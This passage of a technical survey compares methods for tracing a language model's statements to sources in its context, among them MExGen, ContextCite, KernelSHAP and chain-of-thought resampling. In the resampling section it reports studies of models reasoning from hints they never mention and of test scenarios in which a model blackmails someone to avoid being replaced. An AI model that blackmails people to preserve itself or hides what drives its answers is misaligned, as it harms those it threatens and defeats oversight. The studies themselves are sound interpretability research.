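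MExGen also addresses the problem of long inputs by first scoring large units, such as sentences, and then splitting only the most important ones. It splits units whose scores, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, exceed a threshold and rank among the top k. It then scores the resulting mixture of large and small units. In one example, which asks where Beyoncé was born, MExGen keeps the sentence about her occupation whole and splits the next one into "Born", "and", "raised", "in Houston" and a longer phrase about her rise to fame.

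In a context of 40 sentences with ten phrases each, splitting every sentence gives 400 units, while splitting only three gives 67. But a sentence with a low score never gets split. If two sentences repeat the same fact, both may score low at the first stage, and the phrases that carry the fact will then never get their own scores.

MExGen can use leave-one-out, a variant of LIME called C-LIME, or a variant of SHAP. The computation needed for either variant grows in proportion to the number of units. C-LIME fits a weighted linear formula, as LIME does, but it uses about five or ten changed inputs per unit, whereas LIME uses thousands regardless of the text's length. C-LIME also removes only a few units at a time, which keeps the changed inputs close to the original text.

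L-SHAP estimates a unit's effect by removing it together with various sets of its neighbours. In the first version of the paper, Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2024) define the score of unit j as

Σ (v(D without A) − v(D without A and j)) / Z

where D is the full set of units, A runs over small sets of units within a fixed distance of j, and Z is the number of such sets with the same size as A. The number of sets per unit does not grow with the length of the text. However, L-SHAP can't detect that a sentence on the first page repeats one on the last, because it never removes both.

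### How well MExGen finds what matters

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on summaries of news articles from two datasets, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail (CNN/DM), and on questions about short passages from a third, SQuAD. They used models ranging from DistilBART, with 306 million parameters, to Flan-UL2, with 20 billion, and 500 or 1,000 examples for each pair of model and dataset.

Each method was tested by removing its highest-scoring units first and recording how far the response's scalarizer value fell. A good ranking makes the value fall quickly. The results were summarised as the area under the curve of this fall against the share of tokens removed, up to 20%.

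C-LIME and L-SHAP beat PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default method for text, on seven of the eight pairs, although PartitionSHAP had at least as many model calls. The largest gap was for Llama-3-8B on SQuAD, with areas of 56.4 and 57.0 against 38.5. The exception was Flan-UL2 on CNN/DM, where PartitionSHAP scored 33.2 against 32.1 and 32.0. Leave-one-out, with the same units as C-LIME and L-SHAP, was never more than 2.5 points behind the better of the two, so much of their advantage over PartitionSHAP may come from MExGen's units. The test also favours methods that use nearly complete inputs, since it stops once a fifth of the text has been removed. C-LIME did clearly better than ordinary LIME with the same units and number of calls, but that comparison covered only DistilBART on XSUM.

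The choice of scalarizer changed the rankings considerably. For DistilBART on XSUM, the scores from BERT and Sim had a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means identical order. Log Prob's scores correlated at only 0.58 with each of them, and at 0.43 with BART's. Log Prob's scores did well even when evaluated with a different scalarizer, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend it where token probabilities are available. Among the text-only options, BERT came closest to Log Prob.

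People ranked the scalarizers differently. In a study of 88 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company, 57% thought BERT's scores explained the summary better and 35% thought Log Prob's did, while 64% preferred BERT and 31% preferred Log Prob. They also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, although the two had scored almost the same on the automated test. The study used ten articles and summaries from one small model. Participants could judge whether the highlighted text looked like a sensible source for the summary, but not whether the model had depended on it, so their preference for BERT is weak evidence that its scores are more accurate.

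A simpler approach is to ask the model which parts of the input mattered. Monteiro Paes and colleagues numbered the units of the input and had two models rank them by importance to the models' own summaries. The table gives the areas under the curve, which are comparable only within a row because the scale depends on the scalarizer.

| Dataset | Model | Scalarizer | C-LIME | Model's own ranking |
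|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Granite-3.3-8B | Log Prob | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| XSUM | Granite-3.3-8B | BART | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| XSUM | DeepSeek-V3 | BART | 12.7 | 10.5 |
| CNN/DM | Granite-3.3-8B | Log Prob | 17.3 | 7.1 |
| CNN/DM | Granite-3.3-8B | BART | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| CNN/DM | DeepSeek-V3 | BART | 14.1 | 13.5 |

C-LIME won every time, but on the last row the much larger DeepSeek-V3 came close and tied with leave-one-out. Models available now are far stronger than either of these, so the gap may have changed. Other evidence on self-explanation is mixed. In *LLMs Don’t Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne and colleagues (2025) studied models’ descriptions of how an input would have to change to get a different output, and judged these explanations ineffective at best and misleading at worst. But *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*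 (2025) found that models trained on one-word explanations also became more faithful when they could use several words.

### Newer methods for models that return only text

TokenSHAP and MExGen treat each new response as the only one the model could have written. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) instead samples many responses to both the original prompt and a changed one. It replaces a token with one close in meaning instead of deleting it, and measures the similarity between all pairs of responses. If responses to the changed prompt differ from the originals more than the originals differ from one another, the token matters. In one example, the response to a request for legal advice was sensitive to the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. This method measures how responses in general depend on a token, so it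 doesn't trace any particular statement.

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) do almost all the work during training. They collect many prompts and responses from the target model and train a surrogate to distinguish real pairs from mismatched ones, even when it is given only part of the prompt or the response. The surrogate assigns each pair an "energy", which is low when the prompt and response fit together.

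A second, smaller network then learns to select prompt sentences. It is trained so that energy is low between the selected sentences and the chosen part of the response, and high between that part and the unselected sentences. A penalty keeps the selection short. After training, the network can trace a statement without calling the target model, but the training must be repeated for each new target model.

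Rezaee and colleagues describe this as observational attribution, not causal modelling. The surrogate learns which sentences tend to go together, so it may select a context sentence that matches the response even if the model answered from parametric memory. During training, they can also query the target model with shortened prompts, which adds some evidence from real ablations, but they found this step optional on standard benchmarks. The method takes much less computation for someone who needs thousands of traces, but a user who wants to know whether one particular sentence mattered still has to remove it and run the model.

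### The choice of unit

Tokens are the smallest possible sources and often the hardest to interpret. A date or name may span several tokens, and removing one token can turn "1937" into a different number. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes a Captum example that treats the three-token place name "Palm Coast" as one source and replaces it with other place names instead of deleting it. This keeps the sentence natural, but the score then measures the effect of "Palm Coast" compared with those other names, not the effect of mentioning a place at all.

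Tokens with no obvious meaning can also get high scores. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) studied how suggesting that a story's author was in the wrong affected a model's reasoning, and found that large scores clustered on whitespace, delimiters and the question itself. The model may have carried information through those tokens, as it can through other filler, but knowing that a line break was important is of little use to a reader.

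Sentences are a common compromise because they usually contain a complete claim, and a text with one sentence missing is still mostly readable. Scoring whole documents takes fewer model calls and suits a RAG system whose user mainly wants to know which file to open. But a high score for a 20-page report doesn't show which passage mattered.

The choice of unit can also affect whether a source appears to matter at all. Leave-one-out misses two sentences that repeat a date when it removes one sentence at a time, but it detects them when it removes a whole document containing both. MExGen users can exclude parts such as punctuation and prompt templates from scoring. In the 2024 version of their study, Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked participants to choose between scores for sentences alone and scores for a mixture of sentences and phrases, and found no significant preference.

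### Influence through earlier generated text

Teacher forcing can underestimate a source's influence when a statement depends on something the model wrote earlier. Suppose the only information in the context about the bridge's opening date is that construction began in 1933 and took four years. The model answers, "Work began in 1933 and took four years. The bridge therefore opened in 1937." To trace the second sentence, the program removes the source and scores that sentence with the first one still in place. The model can still add four to 1933. With invented numbers, the log-probability of the first sentence might fall from −2 to −14, but that of the second only from −0.3 to −0.5. The source gets a score of 0.2 for the second sentence, though the model would probably not have reached 1937 without it.

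In full, the probability of a late statement a is

P(a | Q, S) = Σ P(h | Q, S) × P(a | Q, S, h)

where h runs over everything the model might write first. Removing a source can change both factors. Teacher forcing keeps one h, the original, and measures only the change in the second factor. This is the source's direct effect on the statement. The total effect also includes the change in what the model writes beforehand. Scoring the whole response would detect the source, with a score of 12.2 in the example, but it would not show that the date depended on it.

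The problem is greater for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with misleading hints. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and found 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and had the model continue from there 100 times.

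The model gave the hinted answer more often when more of its old reasoning was kept, even though the hint was gone. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. The word "Wait", which often comes before a correction, was 30% less common in the responses when the model had seen a hint. Someone tracing the answer who removed the hint but held all the reasoning fixed would miss the influence that the hint had through the reasoning.

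*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) separates the direct effect of a hint from its indirect effect through the reasoning. The indirect effect was present even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint, so searching the reasoning for mentions of a source cannot replace measuring the source's effect.

### Resampling the reasoning

To measure the total effect of a source, the tracer can remove it, have the model write both the reasoning and the answer again many times, and compare how often each answer appears. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, apply the same idea to sentences within the reasoning. For each sentence they generate 100 continuations that keep it and 100 that start just before it, where the model may write something else. They discard replacements with much the same meaning, using embeddings to judge, and compare the two sets of final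 answers. The sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them,

KL = Σ p(a) × log(p(a) / q(a))

where p(a) is the share of answer a after a different sentence and q(a) its share after the original one. It is zero when the shares match. If the original sentence leads to "19" in 80% of runs and "20" in the rest, but a replacement leads to "19" in only 30%, the divergence is about 0.58.

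In one example, a model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first works towards 20, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three. In sentence 13 the model decides to convert the number to decimal first, and continuations from that point are right much more often. An older test, which interrupts the reasoning and forces an immediate answer, misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

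The results come from 20 chains of thought on ten mathematics problems, again with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Forced answers gave the most importance to sentences with calculations, whereas resampling gave more to plans and to sentences that expressed doubt about a step or reversed it. That makes sense if the calculations follow almost automatically from the plan. Resampling takes a lot of computation. The average chain had 144 sentences, so even one set of 100 continuations per sentence means generating about 14,400 for a single response.

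A removed idea may also return later in the continuation. Macar and colleagues count how many times they must resample before it stays away, and measure its importance only in continuations where it never returns. They tested this on scenarios in which a model blackmails someone to avoid being replaced. Sentences about self-preservation stayed away after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcome (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003), while removing plans changed it more. A simpler measure, which does not check whether ideas return, had given all types of sentence about the same importance.

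Replacing a sentence with a handwritten one is less reliable. In the same scenarios, handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect on average, while sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point sometimes eliminated the blackmail. When inserted text didn't fit the model's own reasoning, the model often continued as if the text weren't there or soon contradicted it.

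Another option, which takes less compute, is to keep the response fixed and measure how each generated sentence affects the later ones. The tracer can then follow a chain of influence from the answer back through the reasoning to the context. Bogdan and colleagues do this by blocking the model's attention to one sentence and recording how the token probabilities change in each later sentence. Their results had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling, though the two methods measure partly different things. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared the attention-blocking scores with links between steps that are visible in the text. The scores were not significantly better at identifying these links than picking the nearest steps.

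AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), also scores links between parts of the reasoning. It measures the effect on the sentence the model actually wrote, whereas attention blocking measures how all the token probabilities at that position change. It can also learn from ablations that remove several sentences at once. It needs much less computation than resampling, but each score again measures a direct effect, so the tracer has to combine scores to estimate a source's overall contribution.

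Another common test is to delete part of the reasoning and let the model finish. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), models played a board game and wrote out sequences of future moves. Deleting parts of the reasoning could change the move they chose, but deleting the deep lookahead had little effect. This is evidence that the final choice doesn't depend directly on the lookahead, but any conclusions the model had already drawn from it would still be in the remaining text.

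*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) questions how much individual reasoning steps matter. It compares continuing from a promising point in the reasoning with starting again, using the same total computation for each. Only 1 of 178 cases had a point from which continuing did better than starting again. A sentence can change what the model does next and still be replaceable, because a new attempt may reach the same answer without it. A high resampling score is therefore evidence about how the model reached its answer on this occasion, but not evidence that the answer required that sentence.

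## How does ContextCite trace a statement to sentences in the context?

ContextCite fits an equally weighted regression to a language model's probabilities and adds a penalty that lets it work with few model calls. Cohen-Wang and colleagues published it in 2024, and a lot of later work builds on it or compares against it. For example, *SelfCite* (2025) turns ContextCite's scores into citations, and *AttriBoT* (2024), a set of shortcuts for computing leave-one-out scores, uses ContextCite as a baseline.

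### The algorithm

ContextCite traces a statement in five steps:

1. Split the context into sentences with standard software.
2. Toss a fair coin for each sentence to decide whether to keep it, and repeat this to get a few dozen shortened contexts.
3. Run the model on each shortened context with the original response attached, and record the probability p of the statement, given everything before it.
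4. Convert each p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)).
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the logit from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight in the formula is its attribution score.

The same model calls serve every statement in the response, so only the regression has to run again for each one.

ContextCite fits its linear formula to the logit of the probability because a linear formula can return any number, including values such as 1.3 or −0.2 that cannot be probabilities. For unlikely statements the logit is almost the same as the log-probability (both are about −6.9 when p is 0.001), but the two differ more as p approaches 1. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the logit and only 0.009 to the log-probability. A score of 2.3 means that keeping the sentence multiplies the odds of the statement, p / (1 − p), by about ten.

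The regression is the lasso, which LIME also uses to choose its words. With n ablations, it finds the weights w and the intercept b that minimise

(1/2n) Σ (yᵢ − b − Σ wⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σ |wⱼ|

where yᵢ is the logit in ablation i, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if sentence j was present and 0 if it was not. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 0.01 throughout. Each unit of weight costs the same whether the weight is large or small, so a sentence that barely improves the fit gets a score of exactly zero. The penalty also pulls the other scores slightly towards zero.

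In the ContextCite paper's main example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica in January from a context of 98 sentences. After 32 ablations, two sentences scored 58.1 and 33.9, and the next highest score was 3.06. One of the two is about temperatures on the Antarctic Peninsula and the other is about McMurdo Station. The measured logits fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences were present. The effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one, and a linear formula works well in such a case.

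The response in this example wrongly gives the January temperature at McMurdo as −26°C to −3°C. In the context, −26°C is the mean for August and −3°C is the mean for January. The reader can use the high score to find the sentence that the model misread, as with the bridge that supposedly opened in 1933.

Scores from different responses are not comparable. When the same model wrote that Sir Robert William Askin represented the Liberal Party of Australia, the highest score was only 0.039. The Antarctic answer is longer, so its probability is the product of more token probabilities that can change, and the model may have been able to name Askin's party without the context.

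### Why a few dozen ablations can be enough

A context of 98 sentences has 2⁹⁸ subsets, or about 3 × 10²⁹, and the Antarctic example used 32 of them. Ordinary least squares would have 99 unknowns (98 weights and the intercept) but only 32 equations, so infinitely many formulas would fit perfectly. The lasso penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, so it usually gives most sentences a weight of zero, which is a good guess if only a few sentences matter.

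To see why this can work, suppose that only one of the 98 sentences matters. The statement's probability rises when that sentence is kept and falls when it is removed. Over 32 ablations, the chance that any other given sentence is kept and removed in the same pattern is one in 2³², or about one in four billion. Ten ablations would identify the right sentence more than 90% of the time. Each further ablation halves, on average, the number of wrong sentences that still match the results, so the number of ablations needed grows with the logarithm of the context's length.

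Usually several sentences matter, and small effects from the rest add noise. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a general result for sparse regression that implies the number of ablations needed is at most proportional to k log d, where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter. By that formula, a context of 9,604 sentences would need twice as many ablations as one of 98 if k stayed the same.

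They also checked whether k is small in practice. For 1,000 examples each from CNN/DM and Natural Questions, a set of Google searches paired with Wikipedia articles, they removed each sentence in turn and counted those whose removal changed a statement's probability by a factor of at least two. For 95% of statements, the count was at most 11 in the CNN/DM summaries, where contexts averaged 32 sentences, and at most 6 in the Natural Questions answers, where contexts averaged 103. The true number of influential sentences may be higher, because leave-one-out misses any sentence whose content appears elsewhere in the context. With few ablations, the lasso also predicted the results of new ablations better than ordinary least squares did.

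### How it differs from LIME and KernelSHAP

Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe ContextCite as roughly an extension of LIME to generated text, with equal weights for all ablations. LIME's surrogate only has to approximate the model near the original input, while ContextCite's is meant to hold for any combination of sentences. However, ContextCite keeps or removes each sentence with equal probability, which almost never produces a nearly full or nearly empty context. With 98 sentences, about 95% of the shortened contexts keep between 40 and 58 of them. A ContextCite score therefore describes what a sentence adds to a context with about half its sentences removed, even though the model wrote its response with the full context.

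Without the penalty and with enough ablations, the scores would be the Banzhaf values of the logit. *AttriBoT* describes ContextCite as approximating leave-one-out, which is accurate only when the effects of the sentences are additive, as they nearly were in the Antarctic example.

Unlike KernelSHAP, ContextCite does not force the scores to add up to the total change in v. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' comparison, removing ContextCite's top-ranked sentences lowered the probability of the response more than removing KernelSHAP's, especially when both methods used few ablations. A likely reason is that a model call provides more information when a coin toss decides whether to keep each sentence than when the context is nearly full or nearly empty, as KernelSHAP favours. For example, an ablation that removes only one of 98 sentences provides no information about how the other 97 differ in their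 effects.

ContextCite most closely resembles datamodels, a technique that predicts how a model's output would change if some of its training examples had been left out. ContextCite uses almost the same regression, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues also adopted a test of accuracy from research on datamodels.

### Two measures of accuracy

The top-k log-probability drop measures whether a method finds the most important sources. It is the fall in the log-probability of the response, or of a chosen statement, when the k highest-scoring sources are removed from the full context:

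log P(R | C, Q) − log P(R | C without the top k, Q)

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) covers all the sources. The tester randomly ablates the context several times and, each time, adds up the scores of the remaining sources to get a prediction. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these predictions and the measured probabilities, so it is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

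As an invented example, suppose a model writes "The bridge opened in 1937" from three sentences. A gives 1933 as the year construction began, B adds that the work took four years and that the bridge then opened at once, and C is about the tram line. The log-probability of the statement with all three is −1. An attribution method gives A a score of 4, B a score of 3 and C a score of 0. The tester tries four ablations:

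| Sentences kept | Sum of scores | Measured log-probability | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | −1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 4 | −6 | 2 | 3 |
| B and C | 3 | −5 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 0 | −7 | 4 | 4 |

The method ranks A highest, and removing A lowers the log-probability from −1 to −5, so the top-1 drop is 4. Removing B instead would have lowered it by 5. The top-2 drop is 6. The predicted order swaps two adjacent entries, which gives an LDS of 0.8.

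No method can beat leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because leave-one-out ranks sources by exactly that quantity. LDS has a different limitation. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that models that respond differently to combinations of sources can have the same individual scores, and therefore the same predictions. For example, if two sentences together raise v by 4, each has a Shapley value of 2 whether either one alone is enough for the full increase or the model needs both, so a reader can't tell from the scores which is the case.

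### Results on small models

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite in 2024 on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters). They used up to 1,000 examples each from CNN/DM and two question sets, TyDi QA and HotpotQA. In TyDi QA, the model answers a question from a whole Wikipedia article, which averages 166 sentences. In HotpotQA, it has to combine facts from several short documents, most of them irrelevant. The researchers traced every sentence of each response separately and averaged the results.

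The ContextCite paper compares its method with four others: leave-one-out, average attention weights, gradients and semantic similarity. Semantic similarity compares the embedding of each context sentence with that of the statement, without using the model that generated the statement.

With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all four on both measures, and it improved with 64, 128 and 256. In smaller tests, it also beat the alternatives on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B. With single words as sources, it still did at least as well as the others, but its LDS was lower than with sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a linear formula is less accurate for words because a statement may depend on many words at once, and because words depend on one another more than sentences do.

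*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) repeats the test on newer models. It compares ContextCite's regression with a faster method that learns how heavily to count each of the model's attention components. The faster method performed about as well as the regression on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. A plain average of the attention weights did badly on Phi-3.5-mini, as it had on Phi-3-mini.

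Trinh and colleagues give exact figures for ContextCite and three other methods, including AttriBoT. The table shows some of their results, and higher numbers are better.

| Model | Dataset | LDS, ContextCite | LDS, AttriBoT | Top-1 drop, ContextCite | Top-1 drop, AttriBoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | TyDi QA | 0.97 | 0.88 | 64.2 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | HotpotQA | 0.87 | 0.76 | 41.7 | 23.3 |
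| Llama-3-8B | CNN/DM | 0.94 | 0.85 | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | TyDi QA | 0.96 | 0.94 | 61.7 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 0.87 | 0.85 | 45.2 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | CNN/DM | 0.94 | 0.87 | 51.9 | 104.9 |

ContextCite had the highest LDS in all of these cases and in all three on the larger Qwen3-32B, where it scored 0.90, 0.77 and 0.85. The results for top-1 drop are less consistent. Exact leave-one-out would always score at least as high as any other method on this measure, so AttriBoT's shortcuts seem to have made it less accurate on Llama-3-8B. On Qwen3-8B, removing ContextCite's top sentence had only about half to two thirds of the effect of removing AttriBoT's, even though ContextCite had the higher LDS. A method can evidently predict the effects of random ablations well and still fail to rank the most important sentence first.

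All of these models are small by current standards. ContextCite's LDS on the Qwen models was lower at 32 billion parameters than at 8 billion, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### Is the test circular?

ContextCite computes its scores by removing random halves of the context, and LDS evaluates those scores by again removing random sets of sentences. Trinh and colleagues object that such tests favour methods that resemble the tests. The top-1 drop is close to the definition of leave-one-out, and LDS measures something close to what ContextCite's regression is designed to do. Their results mostly fit this pattern. ContextCite came first on LDS in all nine cases, and AttriBoT came first on the top-1 drop in six.

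Ju, Zhang and colleagues had earlier made the general objection, in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021), that a removal test is itself an attribution method, so it measures how similar the method being tested is to the test. They demonstrated this on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Leave-one-out scored each word by deleting it, Marg scored each word by averaging over likely replacements, and HEDGE measured how well groups of words supported the label when padding replaced all the other words. The table gives the average change in the classifier's output under three tests (higher is better).

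| Method | Delete important words | Replace important words with likely ones | Replace unimportant words with padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scored highest on the test that most resembled its own procedure. ContextCite's lead on LDS is therefore good evidence that it predicts the effects of deleting sentences, but weaker evidence that it would still lead if the tester replaced them with other text.

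Neither measure can show where a fact came from. If the model can state a fact without the context, deleting the sentence that contains it may have little effect, and a method that gives that sentence a low score will do well on both measures. *Cited but Unused* (2026) used ContextCite to judge whether claims came from a passage in the context and found that ContextCite did no better than chance.

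Another way to test the scores is to compare them with passages that people have marked as evidence. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) did this for language models adapted to choose from a list of answers without writing any text. Its method, which uses the model's attention weights, recovered the marked passages better than ContextCite with 128 ablations, LIME or KernelSHAP did. But this comparison tests whether a method finds passages that support the answer, and the model may have used something else. When Ju and colleagues trained a model on reading-comprehension questions and then blanked out the questions, 64% of its answers stayed the same, so human markings would be a poor guide to what such a model had relied on.

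Trinh and colleagues still remove passages, but they check whether the model can answer correctly from the top-ranked ones alone and whether it fails without them. This is closer to what users care about, because a change of wording no longer affects the result. On this measure, TracLLM, which searches long contexts for influential passages, did best in most cases.

The two original measures can be defended because they test the effect of removing sources, which is how Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry define a source's influence. Contributive attribution is the same kind of causal claim, so removing the source tests it directly. Methods can also fail these tests. Semantic similarity, gradients and average attention all did worse than ContextCite, although they didn't have to predict where the fact came from either. The top-k drop is also less circular for ContextCite than it looks, because it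 removes a few sentences from a full context, whereas the regression learned from contexts missing about half their sentences.

This argument is convincing if the reader takes a high LDS to mean only that the scores predict the effects of ablation. To check this for a single response, Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that users keep a few ablations out of the regression and calculate the LDS on those. They recommend this particularly when several sentences may contain the same information, because the linear formula is most likely to fail then.

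## How many model calls does a reliable estimate need?

With ten retrieved documents, about 64 model calls can pick out the important ones nearly as well as exact Shapley values, which take 1,024 calls. For longer contexts, the number of calls needed depends mostly on how many sources matter and how much of the ranking has to be right.

### How the cost grows

Exact Shapley values require computing v for every combination of sources, so the number of calls doubles with each added source. Leave-one-out takes one call for the full context and one for each source. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses a rule of thumb between the two. It makes ten calls per document, except with five or fewer documents, where it tries every combination because that takes fewer calls.

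| Sources | Leave-one-out | Ten calls per source | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 200 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 101 | 1,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

These counts treat all calls as equal, but a call on a longer context takes more computation. *AttriBoT* uses the common estimate that a model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations for every token it reads. With d sources of T tokens each, leave-one-out runs the model on d shortened contexts, each containing d − 1 sources, for a total of

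2 × P × T × d × (d − 1)

operations. Going from 100 sources to 200 therefore makes leave-one-out about four times as expensive.

Methods that remove random halves of the context can avoid this growth by keeping the number of ablations fixed. ContextCite's 32 ablations of the 98-sentence Antarctic context processed about as much text as 16 full contexts, whereas leave-one-out would have processed 97. But a fixed number of calls provides less information per source as the context grows. *Focus-LIME* (2026) calls this attribution dilution and warns that the scores eventually become indistinguishable from noise. It uses a cheaper model to discard irrelevant text first, so that the calls to the main model cover fewer sources.

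*RoPE-LIME* (2026) sets the number of calls to c × log K and describes this as logarithmic growth in the number of sources. However, c and K are settings that also depend on the number of sources, and their best values come from experiments. The formula worked in those tests but isn't guaranteed to work in other contexts.

The number of model calls also multiplies when a tracer follows a chain of influence. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to conversations with a median of 77 sentences, using 64 ablations each time, so at least half of the regressions had more unknowns than equations. Tracing the identified sources back to their own sources raised the share of correct sources recovered from 41.6% to 85.7% on Qwen2.5-7B. Each further trace took another 64 calls, while methods based on attention needed only one.

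Regenerating text takes even more model calls. With teacher forcing, scoring 200 tokens separately takes no more calls than scoring one. A tracer who sees only text would have to give the model the original response up to each token and have it write the next one, for every version of the context. With ten documents and a 200-token response, that is 2,200 calls for leave-one-out and 204,800 for exact Shapley values. If the model samples its tokens at random, each call must also be repeated several times.

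### A test with known Shapley values

Nematov and colleagues tested small numbers of model calls on contexts short enough that they could also compute exact Shapley values. They supplied ten documents with each of 200 questions, 100 from Natural Questions and 100 from BioASQ, a biomedical question set. Five of the documents could contribute to the answer, four were on the same topic but could not, and one was irrelevant. The models were Qwen-3B, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B.

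The study compared leave-one-out with four methods that used 32, 64 or 100 calls. Two of these were KernelSHAP and ContextCite. The other two, TMC-Shapley and Beta-Shapley, come from research on the value of training data.

TMC-Shapley (truncated Monte Carlo Shapley) is permutation sampling that stops adding sources in a given order once the rest are unlikely to change v much. Without truncation, each order of ten documents takes nine new calls, because all orders share the empty and the full context. So 32 calls cover about three orders, and 100 cover about eleven.

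Beta-Shapley draws the size of a combination from a beta distribution, which can favour small or large sizes, and then picks a random combination of that size. It averages each source's marginal contributions over these combinations. The aim is to reduce noise, but the average will not approach the Shapley value, however many calls the program makes, unless all sizes are equally likely or the program corrects for the difference.

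KernelSHAP agreed best with the exact Shapley values, followed closely by ContextCite. With 100 calls, both had a correlation above 0.95 with the exact values. Their rankings of the documents were less accurate. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair, was above 0.7 on BioASQ and above 0.6 on Natural Questions. A tau of 0.6 means that 9 of the 45 document pairs are in the wrong order. Many of these pairs are probably unimportant documents with almost equal scores.

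TMC-Shapley did less well, and Beta-Shapley and leave-one-out did worst. More calls helped the sampling methods, though Beta-Shapley improved only slightly and sometimes got worse. Most methods identified the top document in roughly 80% of cases, so someone who needs only that document gains little from extra calls.

This comparison favours KernelSHAP, because KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values and ContextCite estimates something closer to Banzhaf values. The second experiment used a target that doesn't depend on either kind of value. For each k from 2 to 5, Nematov and colleagues tried removing every set of k documents to find the set whose removal lowered the response's log-probability most. They then measured the share of each method's top k documents that belonged to that set. The table shows this precision for k = 2, where random guessing would score 0.20. NQ stands for Natural Questions.

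| Method | Calls | NQ, Qwen | NQ, Mistral | NQ, Llama | BioASQ, Qwen | BioASQ, Mistral | BioASQ, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley | 1,024 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| KernelSHAP | 32 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| KernelSHAP | 64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP | 100 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| ContextCite | 32 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
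| ContextCite | 64 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| ContextCite | 100 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| TMC-Shapley | 32 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| TMC-Shapley | 64 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| TMC-Shapley | 100 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Beta-Shapley | 32 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Beta-Shapley | 64 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
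| Beta-Shapley | 100 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

With 64 calls, KernelSHAP never scored more than 0.03 below exact Shapley values, which took 16 times as many calls. Leave-one-out did badly on Natural Questions, but on BioASQ it beat ContextCite with 32 calls for two of the three models, using only about a third as many calls. Leave-one-out did much worse on larger sets. For k = 5, it scored between 0.59 and 0.67, compared with 0.50 for random guessing, 0.74 to 0.80 for KernelSHAP with 64 calls, and 0.74 to 0.82 for exact Shapley values.

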